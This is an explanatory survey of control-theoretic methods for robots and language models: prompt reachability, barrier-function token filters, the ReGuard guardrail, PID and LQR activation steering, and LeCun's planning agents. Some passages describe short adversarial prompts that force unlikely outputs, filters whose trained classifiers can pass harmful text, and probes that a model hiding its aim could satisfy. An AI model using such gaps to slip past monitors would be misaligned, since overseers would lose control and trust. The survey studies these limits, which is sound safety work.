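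The hybrid was also easier to modify. With its original planner, the robot could reliably climb obstacles of about 40 cm. Jenelten and colleagues swapped in a planner with a fuller model of the robot's legs, and the robot climbed a 48 cm box without retraining. By contrast, *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that a purely trained policy is hard to redirect to a new objective because it is tied to the reward it trained on. An operator can change its walking speed if speed was an input during training, but can't add a new kind of goal afterwards.

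This flexibility took two weeks of training with more than 4,000 simulated robots, which learned from about 23 years' worth of motion produced by the planner. Adding a designed layer therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the training a system needs. Boston Dynamics also uses a hybrid, and its *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* credits the combination of reinforcement learning and MPC with making the robot more stable in difficult environments.

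### Which tasks suit which method

Song's policy needed a model just as MPC does, because it learned everything in a simulator, so the availability of a good model doesn't by itself determine which method does better. The two methods differ in when they do their calculations. MPC has to solve its planning problem again at every control step, so its model must be simple. Training does its calculations beforehand, so it can use a slower model and randomly vary the drone's properties to prepare for errors. If a simple model is accurate enough, as it was for Recht's moving object, training loses this advantage and wastes data.

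Both methods also need a measurable goal. Drone racing has an unusually convenient one, because the distance to the next gate is easy to calculate and closely related to winning. Training can use a wider range of goals than classical optimal control, but someone still has to choose the score well. The simulated humanoids that hopped on one leg got points for moving forward and lost none for moving strangely.

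Whether training is more efficient than designing a controller depends partly on whether failures can happen harmlessly in simulation. Most of Song's simulated flights early in training ended in a crash, which used only computing time. Training took minutes, while planning the fastest trajectory took hours and contouring control needed an expert at the track. For this task, training was more efficient even after counting the engineers' time. On a real chemical plant, every failure during training would have physical consequences, and needing thousands of times as much data would probably rule training out.

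Real failures matter even more once the machine is in use. A racing team can accept one crash in nine flights if the other eight are fast enough, but an airline can't. Test flights are also a slow way to prove that a machine is safe. Song's policy completed 15 laps in a row on a more powerful drone, but a policy that crashed on 18 percent of laps would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Showing with the same confidence that the crash rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a crash. Designed controllers need test flights too, but for a simple plant an engineer can calculate in advance how much error in the model the controller can tolerate before the machine becomes unstable.

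## How much of a language model's output can be controlled from outside?

Engineers can describe a drone by its position and speed. A language model produces text, so anyone who wants to treat it as a plant first has to decide what its state is and what counts as an action. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues proposed definitions that later work has built on.

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is all the text so far, and the input is any token that someone outside the model adds, such as part of a prompt. When nobody adds a token, the model adds one itself. An output is *reachable* from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it, and the reachable set contains all such outputs. (A prompt that simply writes out the desired output doesn't count.)

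Much of the control theory that works for the heated room does not carry over to language models. A heater can supply 2 units of heat or 2.1, but tokens are discrete, so the controller cannot make its corrections as small as it likes. The text also grows at every step and never returns to an earlier state, so it has no resting state to settle back to after a disturbance. The person and the model take turns adding text, whereas the heater and the weather act on the room at the same time. Even controllability needs a new definition, because adding words can turn one text into another only if the second begins with the first. Bhargava and colleagues therefore apply the concept only to the most recent tokens.

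### What ten tokens can do

Their theorem concerns *self-attention*, the part of the network that passes information between tokens by taking weighted averages. Suppose someone wants a particular output from it. The text they cannot change may pull the result in another direction, and the prompt has to cancel that pull. A prompt of k tokens can cancel at most kγ, where γ depends on the network's weights and the fixed text. The output is therefore unreachable if

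pull of the fixed text > kγ

If the pull is 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer will work. A longer prompt might, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem covers only one self-attention layer. A language model stacks many of these layers with other operations in between, so the theorem doesn't show which sentences a whole model will never produce.

Bhargava and colleagues tested three whole open models of the time, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. For each snippet of Wikipedia, they chose a target for the next token, and a program searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely output. The search succeeded at least 97 percent of the time when the target was the token that really came next, and at least 85 percent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. When the target could be any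 of the about 65,000 tokens in Falcon-7b's vocabulary, the search succeeded 46 percent of the time.

Among the target tokens for which the search found a working prompt, unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as likely ones. Adding four or fewer tokens to the input made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that a prompt can't produce an output. This matters for safety because anyone who can add text to the input has some control over the output.

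These percentages are minimums, because failing to find a prompt that works does not prove that none exists. They also cover only the next token, and steering one token is much easier than steering a paragraph.

### Measuring control over a conversation

People usually want to control a property of the text, such as its length or tone, rather than one token. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures the extent to which this is possible. The starting state is the opening of a conversation, and the inputs are the user's messages. A *readout* turns each reply into a value, such as its number of characters. A value is reachable from an opening if some series of messages leads to it, and the model is controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every opening.

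Nobody can try every message and every opening, so the method samples them and relaxes the definitions. It sorts the readout into N bins and ignores any bin that comes up with a probability below p. The chance that m independent trials all miss a particular bin is then at most (1 − p)^m, and the chance that they miss at least one of the N bins is at most N times that. Keeping this below δ requires

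m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N trials. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, this comes to 104 trials. In a check on the model Gemma3-4B, about 40 were enough.

A second theorem covers the openings, and requires only that a value be reachable from most of them, set at 90 percent in these experiments. If a value is unreachable from more than a tenth of openings, the chance that it can be reached from all of 61 random ones is less than 0.2 percent. Testing control over formality took 204 trials from each of 61 openings, or 12,444 conversations. The calculation doesn't require knowing the network's internals, which is a great advantage with one this complicated.

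Cheng and colleagues' list of controllable values is more trustworthy than their list of failures. Their method keeps a value only if all 61 openings reach it, so it would keep a value that works from 95 percent of openings only about 4 percent of the time. They describe their estimate as free of false negatives, which is true for values reachable from every opening but not for their looser target of 90 percent of openings.

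The table shows the share of each range that three small language models could reach within five turns. The first message included five worked examples, and the models always output the most likely next token.

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 100 percent | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Length, from 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
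| An even or an odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Controllability was therefore partial and depended on both the model and the task. Gemma3-4B did best on word length but failed on even and odd numbers. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality.

The formality task was a closed loop with a good error signal. After each miss, the model automatically received its target score, its actual score, and whether its text had been too formal or too informal. When asked for 25.65 percent, Qwen3-4B first scored 12.27, then 25.24 after the correction. When asked for 96.31, it scored 99.72 and stayed above 99.6 despite repeated feedback that it was too formal. Its fifth attempt was identical to its second. A thermostat's designer decides how an error changes the heat, but here the model had to work out how to change its text in response to the error, and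 it had no dependable way of doing so.

Reaching a value is also different from producing it on request. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it scored 0 because each request failed from at least one opening. When the models instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, all three scored 100 percent on this task but followed requests less faithfully. Two image generators covered the whole range of colour saturation, yet the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call saturation "theoretically controllable" for those two models in an appendix, but their main text calls it uncontrollable, which is the better description for an operator choosing a set point.

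Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models could reach more of the formality range. But without worked examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 25 points on average, compared with 33 for random guessing. The study did not include the leading models of 2026, which are far larger and may do much better.

Each guarantee applies only to the openings, messages and readout that the tester chose. With p at 0.05, the method also leaves out any output that appears in fewer than one trial in twenty, which is far too coarse to rule out serious harm. Sorting text into "safe" and "unsafe" and lowering p to 0.001 would take about 3,700 trials per opening. That is feasible, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover an attacker's messages, because an attacker won't choose them the way the tester did.

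### Filtering each token

A filter can correct a language model's output at every token, whereas a prompt acts before the model starts writing. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that reliable behaviour needs correction during writing, because what counts as safe depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can cover all of those in advance.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, adapted the control barrier function for this purpose. They compare the growing text to a vehicle's path and unwanted text to an obstacle. A function h scores the text, with positive values for acceptable text and negative values for unacceptable text. Before the model adds a token, the filter tries out the candidates and keeps those for which

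h(text with the new token) ≥ γ · h(text so far)

The same rule kept the machine in the track example short of its limit, with γ set to 0.75 in that case. The filter sets the probability of each candidate that fails the rule to zero and scales up the probabilities of the others.

For example, suppose the text scores 0.8 and γ is 0.7, so the new score must be at least 0.56. The model gives "but" a probability of 50 percent, "and" 30 percent and "so" 20 percent, and these words would bring the score to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. The filter removes "but", which leaves "and" with 60 percent and "so" with 40. A plain blacklist, which is the same filter with γ = 0, would allow all three words because every score is still positive. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that the filter meets the rule with the smallest possible change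 to the model's probabilities, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

Researchers tested the barrier filter by making Llama 3, an open model from Meta, write only positive text. A *classifier*, a smaller network trained to sort text into positive, neutral and negative, scored the text. The researchers report that the filter kept the text positive with fewer interventions. The filter works without retraining the model or accessing its weights, but it must run the classifier on many candidate tokens at every step.

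A filter that looks only one token ahead can be too cautious. A strict one might block a sentence that starts by denying that you will be a good researcher, even though the sentence could end by saying that you already are one. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore propose a version that looks several tokens ahead.

Other versions stay further from the boundary. In simulations from *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), an ordinary barrier filter typically let the score fall to 0.08 above the toxicity limit, while a stricter one kept it 0.34 above. The stricter filter used more than 50 times as much control effort. In 1.3 percent of its trials, the score still entered the margin the filter was supposed to protect, but it never crossed the limit.

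### What the proof covers

The barrier proof concerns the score h, which comes from a trained classifier. If the classifier rates a dangerous text as safe, the filter can meet its guarantee at every token and still deliver that text. The room had the same problem when its thermometer read 3 degrees too high, but a thermometer is much easier to check than a judgement about harm.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* strengthens the objection. It proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, control over the first token alone is enough to turn any function that meets some mild conditions into a barrier function. This lets engineers build filters from almost any classifier. But the proof would also hold for a classifier that had learned to detect something irrelevant, so it is no evidence that a given classifier detects harm.

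Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that their classifier learned from whole texts and may misjudge fragments such as "It is a". Amo Alonso and Pavone argue against relying on training because it cannot cover every context, and this applies to the classifier's training too. *BarrierSteer* (2026) criticises most barrier methods for assuming that the safety constraint is known in advance, and learns it from data instead. Nobody then has to write the constraint down, but the sensor is still a trained component. The guarantee of "almost sure" safety in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) has a similar limit, since it can cover only the unsafe output that its safety measure detects.

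Filters can still be useful despite this objection. If a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful texts, a filter built on it could cut harmful output by up to a factor of twenty. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the filter keeps searching for tokens that score well and will sometimes find text that the classifier wrongly scores as harmless. Developers have to test the classifier to learn how much it catches, just as they test a trained model to judge it.

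### Recovering instead of refusing

When the filter detects a problem, stopping is usually safe for a chatbot. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that blocking suspicious answers consistently reduced harm, while having a model rewrite them worked better for some models than for others. Aggressive intervention also made the system refuse many harmless requests.

Correction works poorly if it starts too late. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) criticises earlier control methods for this, and uses reachable sets to detect continuations that are heading towards unsafe text. *RBCBF* instead goes back to a chosen earlier point in the text and corrects from there.

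For an agent that acts in the world, refusing can itself be dangerous. A car whose driver stops giving commands near an obstacle may hit it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard with two parts, a monitor and a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor predicts failure. Both learn from the quantity

V = the largest, over all strategies, of the smallest future margin

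where the margin is the distance to failure. For the machine on the track, V was 1 when it could still brake 1 unit short of its limit, and −2 when even full braking would carry it 2 units past. ReGuard tries to hand over control while V is still positive.

In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car from a written description of the scene. ReGuard's fallback policy, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs when it drove by itself. A controller given the car's exact position did so in 85 percent, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 40 percent.

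Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that could only stop. It had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash and often raised the alarm too late to prevent one. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard's two parts together, and the same guardrail improved three driving models without retraining any of them.

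ReGuard worked less well when it could only give advice. When a second language model played the driver, ReGuard's warnings raised the success rate from 45 to 64 percent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26 to 42 percent.

In a shopping test, an agent had to bring the total price of a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, but so did GPT-4o without any guardrail. Eight baskets are too few to show which is better, though the result suggests that stronger models may not need a guardrail for tasks this simple.

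ReGuard partly answers the objection about the sensor. Its training signal is a measured outcome, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, instead of a classifier's rating of some text. But in use, the monitor has to predict that outcome from a written description, and its predictions are often too optimistic. It recognised only 56 percent of the actions that the fallback policy could not recover from. The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks given to AI agents don't have. The monitor has to be trained for one fixed definition of failure.

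## Can feedback inside a language model replace retraining it?

The barrier filters and ReGuard act on a model's words or on the actions it proposes. A controller can also act inside the network, on its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it might replace some retraining. So far it has done well at narrow tasks that a classifier can score, such as making text less toxic. The evidence that it could replace retraining more broadly is weak, and in one large comparison most versions did far worse than a prompt.

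### Directions for concepts

A language model has a few dozen layers, and each passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Researchers can find such a direction by running the model on texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then subtracting the second group's average activations from the first's. *Activation steering* adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes.

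Suppose the lists had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 3) for polite texts and (1, 0) for rude ones. The steering vector is then (4, 3), and adding it to the activations of an average rude text moves them to the polite average. But adding it to the activations of an average polite text moves them to (9, 6), which may be far from anything the network usually handles. Adding a fixed vector is open-loop control, like the heater that always supplied 2 units, because nothing measures the activations first.

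To close the loop, engineers treat the layers as steps in time:

x(k+1) = f_k(x(k) + u(k))

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that layer k passes on, u(k) is the correction, and f_k is the next layer's computation. The model runs through all its layers once for every token, and a controller can measure and correct x(k) at each layer. The heated room followed the same equation at every step, but each layer of a network does something different. The number of layers is also limited, so a correction that takes a hundred steps to settle is too slow to be useful.

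### The smallest sufficient push

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, designed a controller that intervenes only when it has to. For each layer they train a *probe*, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and estimates from it how toxic the text is, for example. The operator chooses an allowed range. If the reading is within the range, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the reading back to the nearest limit:

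u = w × (limit − w·x) / |w|²

where w is the probe's list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum, and the limit is the value that the sum has to reach.

In the two-number example, let w be (0.8, 0.6), which points the same way as the steering vector. The reading is then 5.8 for the average polite text and 0.8 for the average rude one. If the operator requires a reading of at least 4.8, the rude text gets a push of 4 units, a text with a reading of 4.3 gets a push of 0.5, and the polite text gets none.

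After the correction, the probe's reading is always within the allowed range. Cheng and Amo Alonso reserve the word "control" for methods with a guarantee like this and call the rest "steering". But the guarantee covers the activations, and it extends to the text only under assumptions they call rigid. The probes were also right only about 90 percent of the time for toxicity and 80 percent for sentiment on texts they had not trained on.

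Cheng and Amo Alonso tested their controller on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its task was to make the models' text less toxic or less negative, or to switch it from English to Spanish. They compared the controller with two other steering methods and with prompting versions of the models trained to follow instructions. It reduced toxicity and negativity about as well as these alternatives and produced the most natural text, as measured by *perplexity*, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text (lower is better).

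The push is the smallest possible only for the layer that receives it, because the controller does not account for how later layers will process it. Cheng and Amo Alonso first set up the problem for all layers together, but solving it that way would have required a slow calculation for every token.

### Adding an integral term

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several popular steering methods amount to proportional control. The error r(k) at layer k is the average activation of the desired examples minus the average of the undesired ones, and the methods multiply it by a gain. They therefore share the weakness of the proportional heater, which never quite reached its set point. The proposed remedy is the full PID formula, with layers in place of moments:

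u(k) = K_P·r(k) + K_I·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_D·(r(k) − r(k−1))

As in the heated room, the integral term is meant to remove the lasting error, which here is a gap between the two groups' averages, and the derivative term is meant to limit overshoot.

A one-number version shows the remaining gap. Let the gap start at 10, and suppose that every layer passes on whatever is left of it and adds 1 unit of its own:

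r(k+1) = r(k) − u(k) + 1

The extra unit stands for the differences between individual texts, which a correction based on averages can't fully match. With only a proportional gain of 0.5, the gap goes 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and settles at 2, where the correction is 1 unit per layer, which cancels what each layer adds. Adding an integral gain of 0.1 changes the sequence to 10, 6, 3, 0.9, −0.45. The gap overshoots to −1.6 at the seventh layer after the start, comes within 0.1 of zero by the fifteenth, and stays there. The running total of the gaps settles at 10, so the integral term supplies the whole correction of 1 unit per layer.

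Fifteen layers is about half the depth of a typical 8-billion-parameter model, so an integral term has few layers in which to act. In this example, adding a derivative term with a gain of 0.1 slightly increases the overshoot, to 1.65, because it slows the initial correction and lets the running total grow larger. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that derivative action reduces the first overshoot, but the proof assumes that the controllers with and without it reach the peak with the same error and running total. In practice, the derivative term changes both. Their experiments are better evidence for the claim. In an untrained network with 150 layers, the proportional controller left a lasting error, adding the integral term removed that error but caused a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term removed most of the overshoot.

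In the main test, two models continued 1,000 prompts that often lead to toxic text. On Llama3-8B, PID steering cut the share of toxic continuations, as measured by a classifier, from 5.8 to 0.72 percent, while the best proportional method reached 1.21 percent. On Gemma2-2B, PID steering cut it from 4.17 to 0.51 percent, and the best proportional method reached 0.68 percent. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between runs, and most of the improvement came from the proportional part. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell slightly, from 65.3 to 64.5 percent for Llama and from 53.1 to 51.3 percent for Gemma.

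However, PID steering essentially runs without feedback once the model is in use. Nguyen and colleagues calculate its corrections in advance, using gaps between groups of training examples as the errors, so every later prompt gets the same corrections whatever its activations are. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) makes this criticism and calls the result "effectively" open loop. It is like a heating timetable that an engineer worked out with a PID controller in an average winter and then left running without the thermometer.

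### Looking ahead through the layers

Skifstad and colleagues wanted a controller that reads the current activations and predicts how later layers will change its corrections. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) does this for a linear system, but a language model is far from linear.

Their solution approximates each layer with a table of numbers, its *Jacobian*, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. This works for small changes in any smooth layer, but if the table were very different for every text, the controller would have to recalculate everything for every token. Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared their main directions on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Even for prompts on one subject, it was only about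 0.5 in the middle layers. A single table per layer is therefore a rough model, though much better than chance.

They calculate one Jacobian per layer, at the average activations of the desired examples, and work backwards from the last layer to get a table of gains K for each. The correction during use is

u = (target − v·x) × Kv

Here v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and v·x is how strongly the concept is currently present. A purely reactive controller would push along v. Multiplying by K adjusts the push for how later layers will transform it. The target at each layer is the distance between the two groups' averages at that layer, multiplied by a number λ that the operator chooses.

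The study also gives a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference path. In words, the deviation at layer k is at most

what remains of the starting deviation + what remains of each earlier layer's error

and each layer's error is at most ε + ½L × (deviation at that layer)². The number ε measures how far the reference path is from one the model would really follow, and L measures how strongly the layer curves away from its linear approximation. If the controlled layers shrink deviations fast enough, old errors fade and the bound stays small.

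This is weaker than it sounds because L is hard to calculate for a transformer layer. Skifstad and colleagues used the largest value they saw in samples, but a text they did not sample could produce a larger one. The bound held in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. On unusual prompts, such as Japanese text or attempts to provoke harmful output, the bound became looser but the tracking stayed stable. The controller in these runs corrected every deviation from the reference path, while the steering controller corrects only the deviation along the concept's direction, so the runs don't test the steering controller directly.

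### Less damage for the same effect

Skifstad and colleagues compared their controller with other steering methods on the same kind of toxicity test, using five runs of 1,000 prompts. The other methods included PID steering and their own variant of it, in which a PID controller reads the live activations. The table shows toxic continuations and MMLU scores for two of the models they tested.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: toxic | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Qwen-2.5-14B: toxic | Qwen-2.5-14B: MMLU |
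|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.1% | 66% | 3.3% | 79% |
| Fixed addition | 0.6% | 48% | 0.2% | 61% |
| PID steering | 0.7% | 67% | 3.5% | 78% |
| PID with live readings | 0.7% | 66% | 0.6% | 79% |
| LQR steering | 0.1% | 67% | 0.1% | 79% |

Fixed addition removed nearly as much toxicity from Qwen as LQR did, but it lowered the model's exam score by 18 points. The main benefit of feedback here was less damage, as one would expect from a controller that does not intervene on harmless text. PID steering did not reduce Qwen's toxicity. The method may be at fault, or Skifstad and colleagues may have tuned it poorly, since the drone comparisons showed how easily researchers can undertune a rival's controller.

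LQR steering also made the text less natural, raising perplexity from 6.7 to 8.4 on Llama-3-8B and from 9.0 to 22.4 on Qwen-2.5-3B. With the live PID controller, the same Qwen model's perplexity was 376. On Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, LQR cut toxicity from 5.6 to 1.1 percent, a smaller improvement than on most of the other models.

The advantage of LQR over the live PID controller is less clear when both produce similarly varied text. In a separate test with highly toxic prompts, LQR at its strongest setting left 1.0 percent of Gemma-2-2B's continuations toxic, and 56 percent of word pairs were distinct. PID at a middle setting left 0.4 percent toxic, with 58 percent of word pairs distinct. LQR did better on Llama-3-8B. PID is the simpler controller and might often be good enough, as it is in industry.

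The researchers also tried to make models more truthful, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always refused to answer would score zero. LQR steering raised this score from 53 to 76 on Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55 to 85 on Qwen-2.5-32B, but each model lost about 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The gains may be inflated, because the researchers found the truth direction using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version they tested on.

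### The dial and its cost

Steering has practical advantages over retraining. An operator can switch it off and restore the original model exactly, or use different settings for different users of the same weights. Finding a steering direction takes two averages over example texts. LQR also requires calculating the Jacobians, but no training.

It also gives the operator an adjustable setting, λ, although its values are hard to interpret. Skifstad and colleagues had Llama-3-8B continue "Once upon a time" while steering it towards football and church at the same time. With λ at 1, 61 percent of the stories involved football and 18 percent involved church. At 2.5, the figures were 90 and 62 percent. Raising λ reliably increased both, but the same value had a different effect on each concept, so λ does not specify a result the way a thermostat setting specifies a temperature.

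Feedback can substantially increase the time and memory needed to run a model. LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens a second on one graphics card, and its gains took up 2 gigabytes of memory on top of the model's 9.6. A fine-tuned model of the same size runs at its original speed, so a company that serves a model to millions of people could save money by paying for fine-tuning once. Fixed addition needs almost no extra time or memory, but it did the most damage in the toxicity tests.

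LQR's 2 gigabytes of gains also weaken the claim that feedback designs are interpretable. Anyone can understand the rule that produces the correction, and can read the concept's current strength and its target. But no one could predict what the model will write by looking through the gains, as one could predict the heater's behavior from its gain of 0.4. PID steering is simpler, with three gains and one direction per layer, though its effect still depends on how the network responds to the correction.

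### Prompts and fine-tuning

Neither the PID study nor the LQR study compared its controller with a fine-tuned model. The best evidence for that comparison comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to make two Gemma models work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the question scores zero.

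Prompting scored 0.89 on average. The best fine-tuning method scored 0.74, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, scored 0.62. Adding a difference of averages scored only 0.24. Another steering vector scored 0.54, but Wu and colleagues had to train it to both detect and induce a concept. Going from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter model raised the score for prompting from about 0.7 to 1.07 but did not raise the score for the difference of averages. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions.

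The same directions detected concepts very well. Given one text with a concept and one without, the difference of averages ranked them correctly about 94 percent of the time, slightly better than asking a language model. In control terms, the direction works well as a sensor but poorly as an actuator. Activations may move in a certain direction when a text mentions a bridge, but pushing them in that direction won't necessarily produce a sensible text about a bridge.

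These results seem to conflict with the success against toxicity because the tasks are different. About 95 percent of the continuations in the toxicity tests were already harmless, so a good controller could leave most of them alone. AxBench required methods to change every answer while keeping it on topic. Its steering methods also used a strength fixed in advance for each concept and had no set point to correct towards, so the results are little evidence about closed-loop steering. A fair test would be to run the LQR controller on AxBench's tasks.

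The benchmark is also a limited test of retraining. Fine-tuning used about 72 examples per concept, far fewer than developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. More examples might well have improved the fine-tuned models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to steering with sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, which researchers then label. Steering with these features scored 0.17 in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled the features with the help of supervised examples, and got close to LoRA's score. This large improvement suggests that poor labels had caused much of the low score. However, LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

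A prompt is also easier to create than a steering vector, and it works without access to the model's activations. But steering doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, and a user can't remove it by arguing with the model. This could matter if a model starts to ignore its prompt during a long conversation, but the toxicity tests stopped after 100 tokens, so they didn't cover that case.

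### What the probe can't see

Closed-loop steering still learns its sensor from data. Someone has to collect toxic and harmless examples, and any bias in them becomes part of the learned direction. Cheng and Amo Alonso used the same classifiers to label the probes' training texts for toxicity and sentiment and to grade the results. This is a reasonable way to test whether control over the activations carries over to the text, but success means agreement with the classifiers, and people might judge the text differently. In the PID study, toxicity on Llama3-8B fell eightfold as measured by the classifier, but less than fourfold, from 15 to 4.4 percent, as measured by a language model used as a second judge.

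Advocates can reply that a direction learned from one set of texts often works on another. When Skifstad and colleagues applied their toxicity directions to a different collection of online comments, the share of toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B fell from 7.2 to 0.2 percent. The learned part is also small, and developers can test it separately. Retraining depends on learned judgements too, since a reward model is a much larger classifier with the same weakness.

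This reply is reasonable for toxicity, which people can recognise when they see it, but much less convincing for the failures that worry safety researchers most. To find a direction for "is hiding its real aim", developers would need examples in which they already knew that a model was doing this. They could tell a model to play the part, but they might then find the direction for playing a part instead. A controller could meet its guarantee by holding that reading at zero in every layer while the model went on hiding its aim, as with the heater and its faulty thermometer.

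The property also has to be detectable in activations at a single moment, as toxicity more or less is. Whether an agent's hundred small actions add up to a theft depends on how they combine, and the probe might not flag any of them individually.

Finally, steering can only draw on what a model has already learned. It can make a model more likely to give a correct answer instead of a popular myth, which probably explains much of the improvement on TruthfulQA, but it can't teach the model chemistry. None of the methods in the table raised MMLU scores by more than about a point. Steering therefore can't replace pretraining, but this limit is a weaker argument against replacing RLHF, which also works largely by changing which of its existing abilities a model uses. But RLHF can change how a model handles thousands of kinds of request at once, including many that no one has named. With steering,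 an operator needs a direction and a target for each property, and has to make sure that the corrections don't interfere with one another.

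## Can an AI agent plan under safety constraints instead of acting from training alone?

Activation steering changes how a model writes, but it doesn't predict what will happen if an agent acts on the text. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants to build agents that use such predictions to plan. In his *objective-driven* design, an agent predicts the results of many possible actions, rules out or penalises the dangerous ones, and carries out the best of the rest. This design is the most developed proposal for making AI agents controllable by design. Researchers have tested the planning on real and simulated robots, but the main experiments left out the safety rules.

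### The parts and the calculation

LeCun proposed the design in a 2022 position paper. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, lists its parts. *Perception* turns camera images or other readings into a *representation*, a list of numbers that summarises the state of the world. A world model predicts how an action will change that representation. A *task cost* measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and *guardrail costs* measure how dangerous that state is. An *actor* searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

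Over T steps, the actor chooses actions a(0), …, a(T−1) to minimise

task cost of s(T) + guardrail costs of s(1), …, s(T)

where s(t+1) = P(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, P is the world model, and s(0) comes from perception. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, not only the last one. The slides call this procedure "identical to Model Predictive Control", the method that many walking robots used before trained policies. Engineers traditionally wrote the model themselves, but here a network learns it from data.

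LeCun also wants agents to plan at several levels. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport and catch a plane, and a lower level would plan to go down to the street and find a taxi. Each level would set goals for the one below and have its own guardrails.

### A guardrail that changes the plan

Suppose the heated room now contains seedlings and is at 15 degrees. The operator wants it at 20 degrees after two steps, using as little heat as possible. Some of the heat added in the first step would leak away, so the best plan leaves the heater off for that step, lets the room cool to 13.5 degrees, and then adds 7.85 units of heat in the second step.

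Suppose a guardrail requires that the temperature never fall below 14 degrees. The plan that uses the fewest units ends at exactly the right temperature but breaks this rule at the first step. The best permitted plan adds 0.5 units, which keeps the room at 14 degrees, and then 7.4 units. It uses 7.9 units in total, so protecting the seedlings takes very few extra units.

This guardrail is a hard limit, but LeCun's diagrams show guardrails as costs, which a planner can trade off against other costs. In this room, each degree below 14 saves a tenth of a unit of heat. A penalty smaller than that per degree would not change the plan, while a larger one would work as well as the hard limit. Someone therefore has to set a large enough penalty for danger or use hard limits.

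The design's main advantage for controllability is that the operator can change the limit without retraining. Raising it from 14 to 15 degrees doesn't change how the room behaves, so the world model stays the same. A trained policy would need further training or a separate safety filter to meet the new limit.

### LeCun's case for planning

In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun divides agents into those that go straight from a state to an action and those that plan. He puts agents built on language models in the first group. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that acting without being able to predict the consequences is "a very bad way to produce an action" and might be dangerous.

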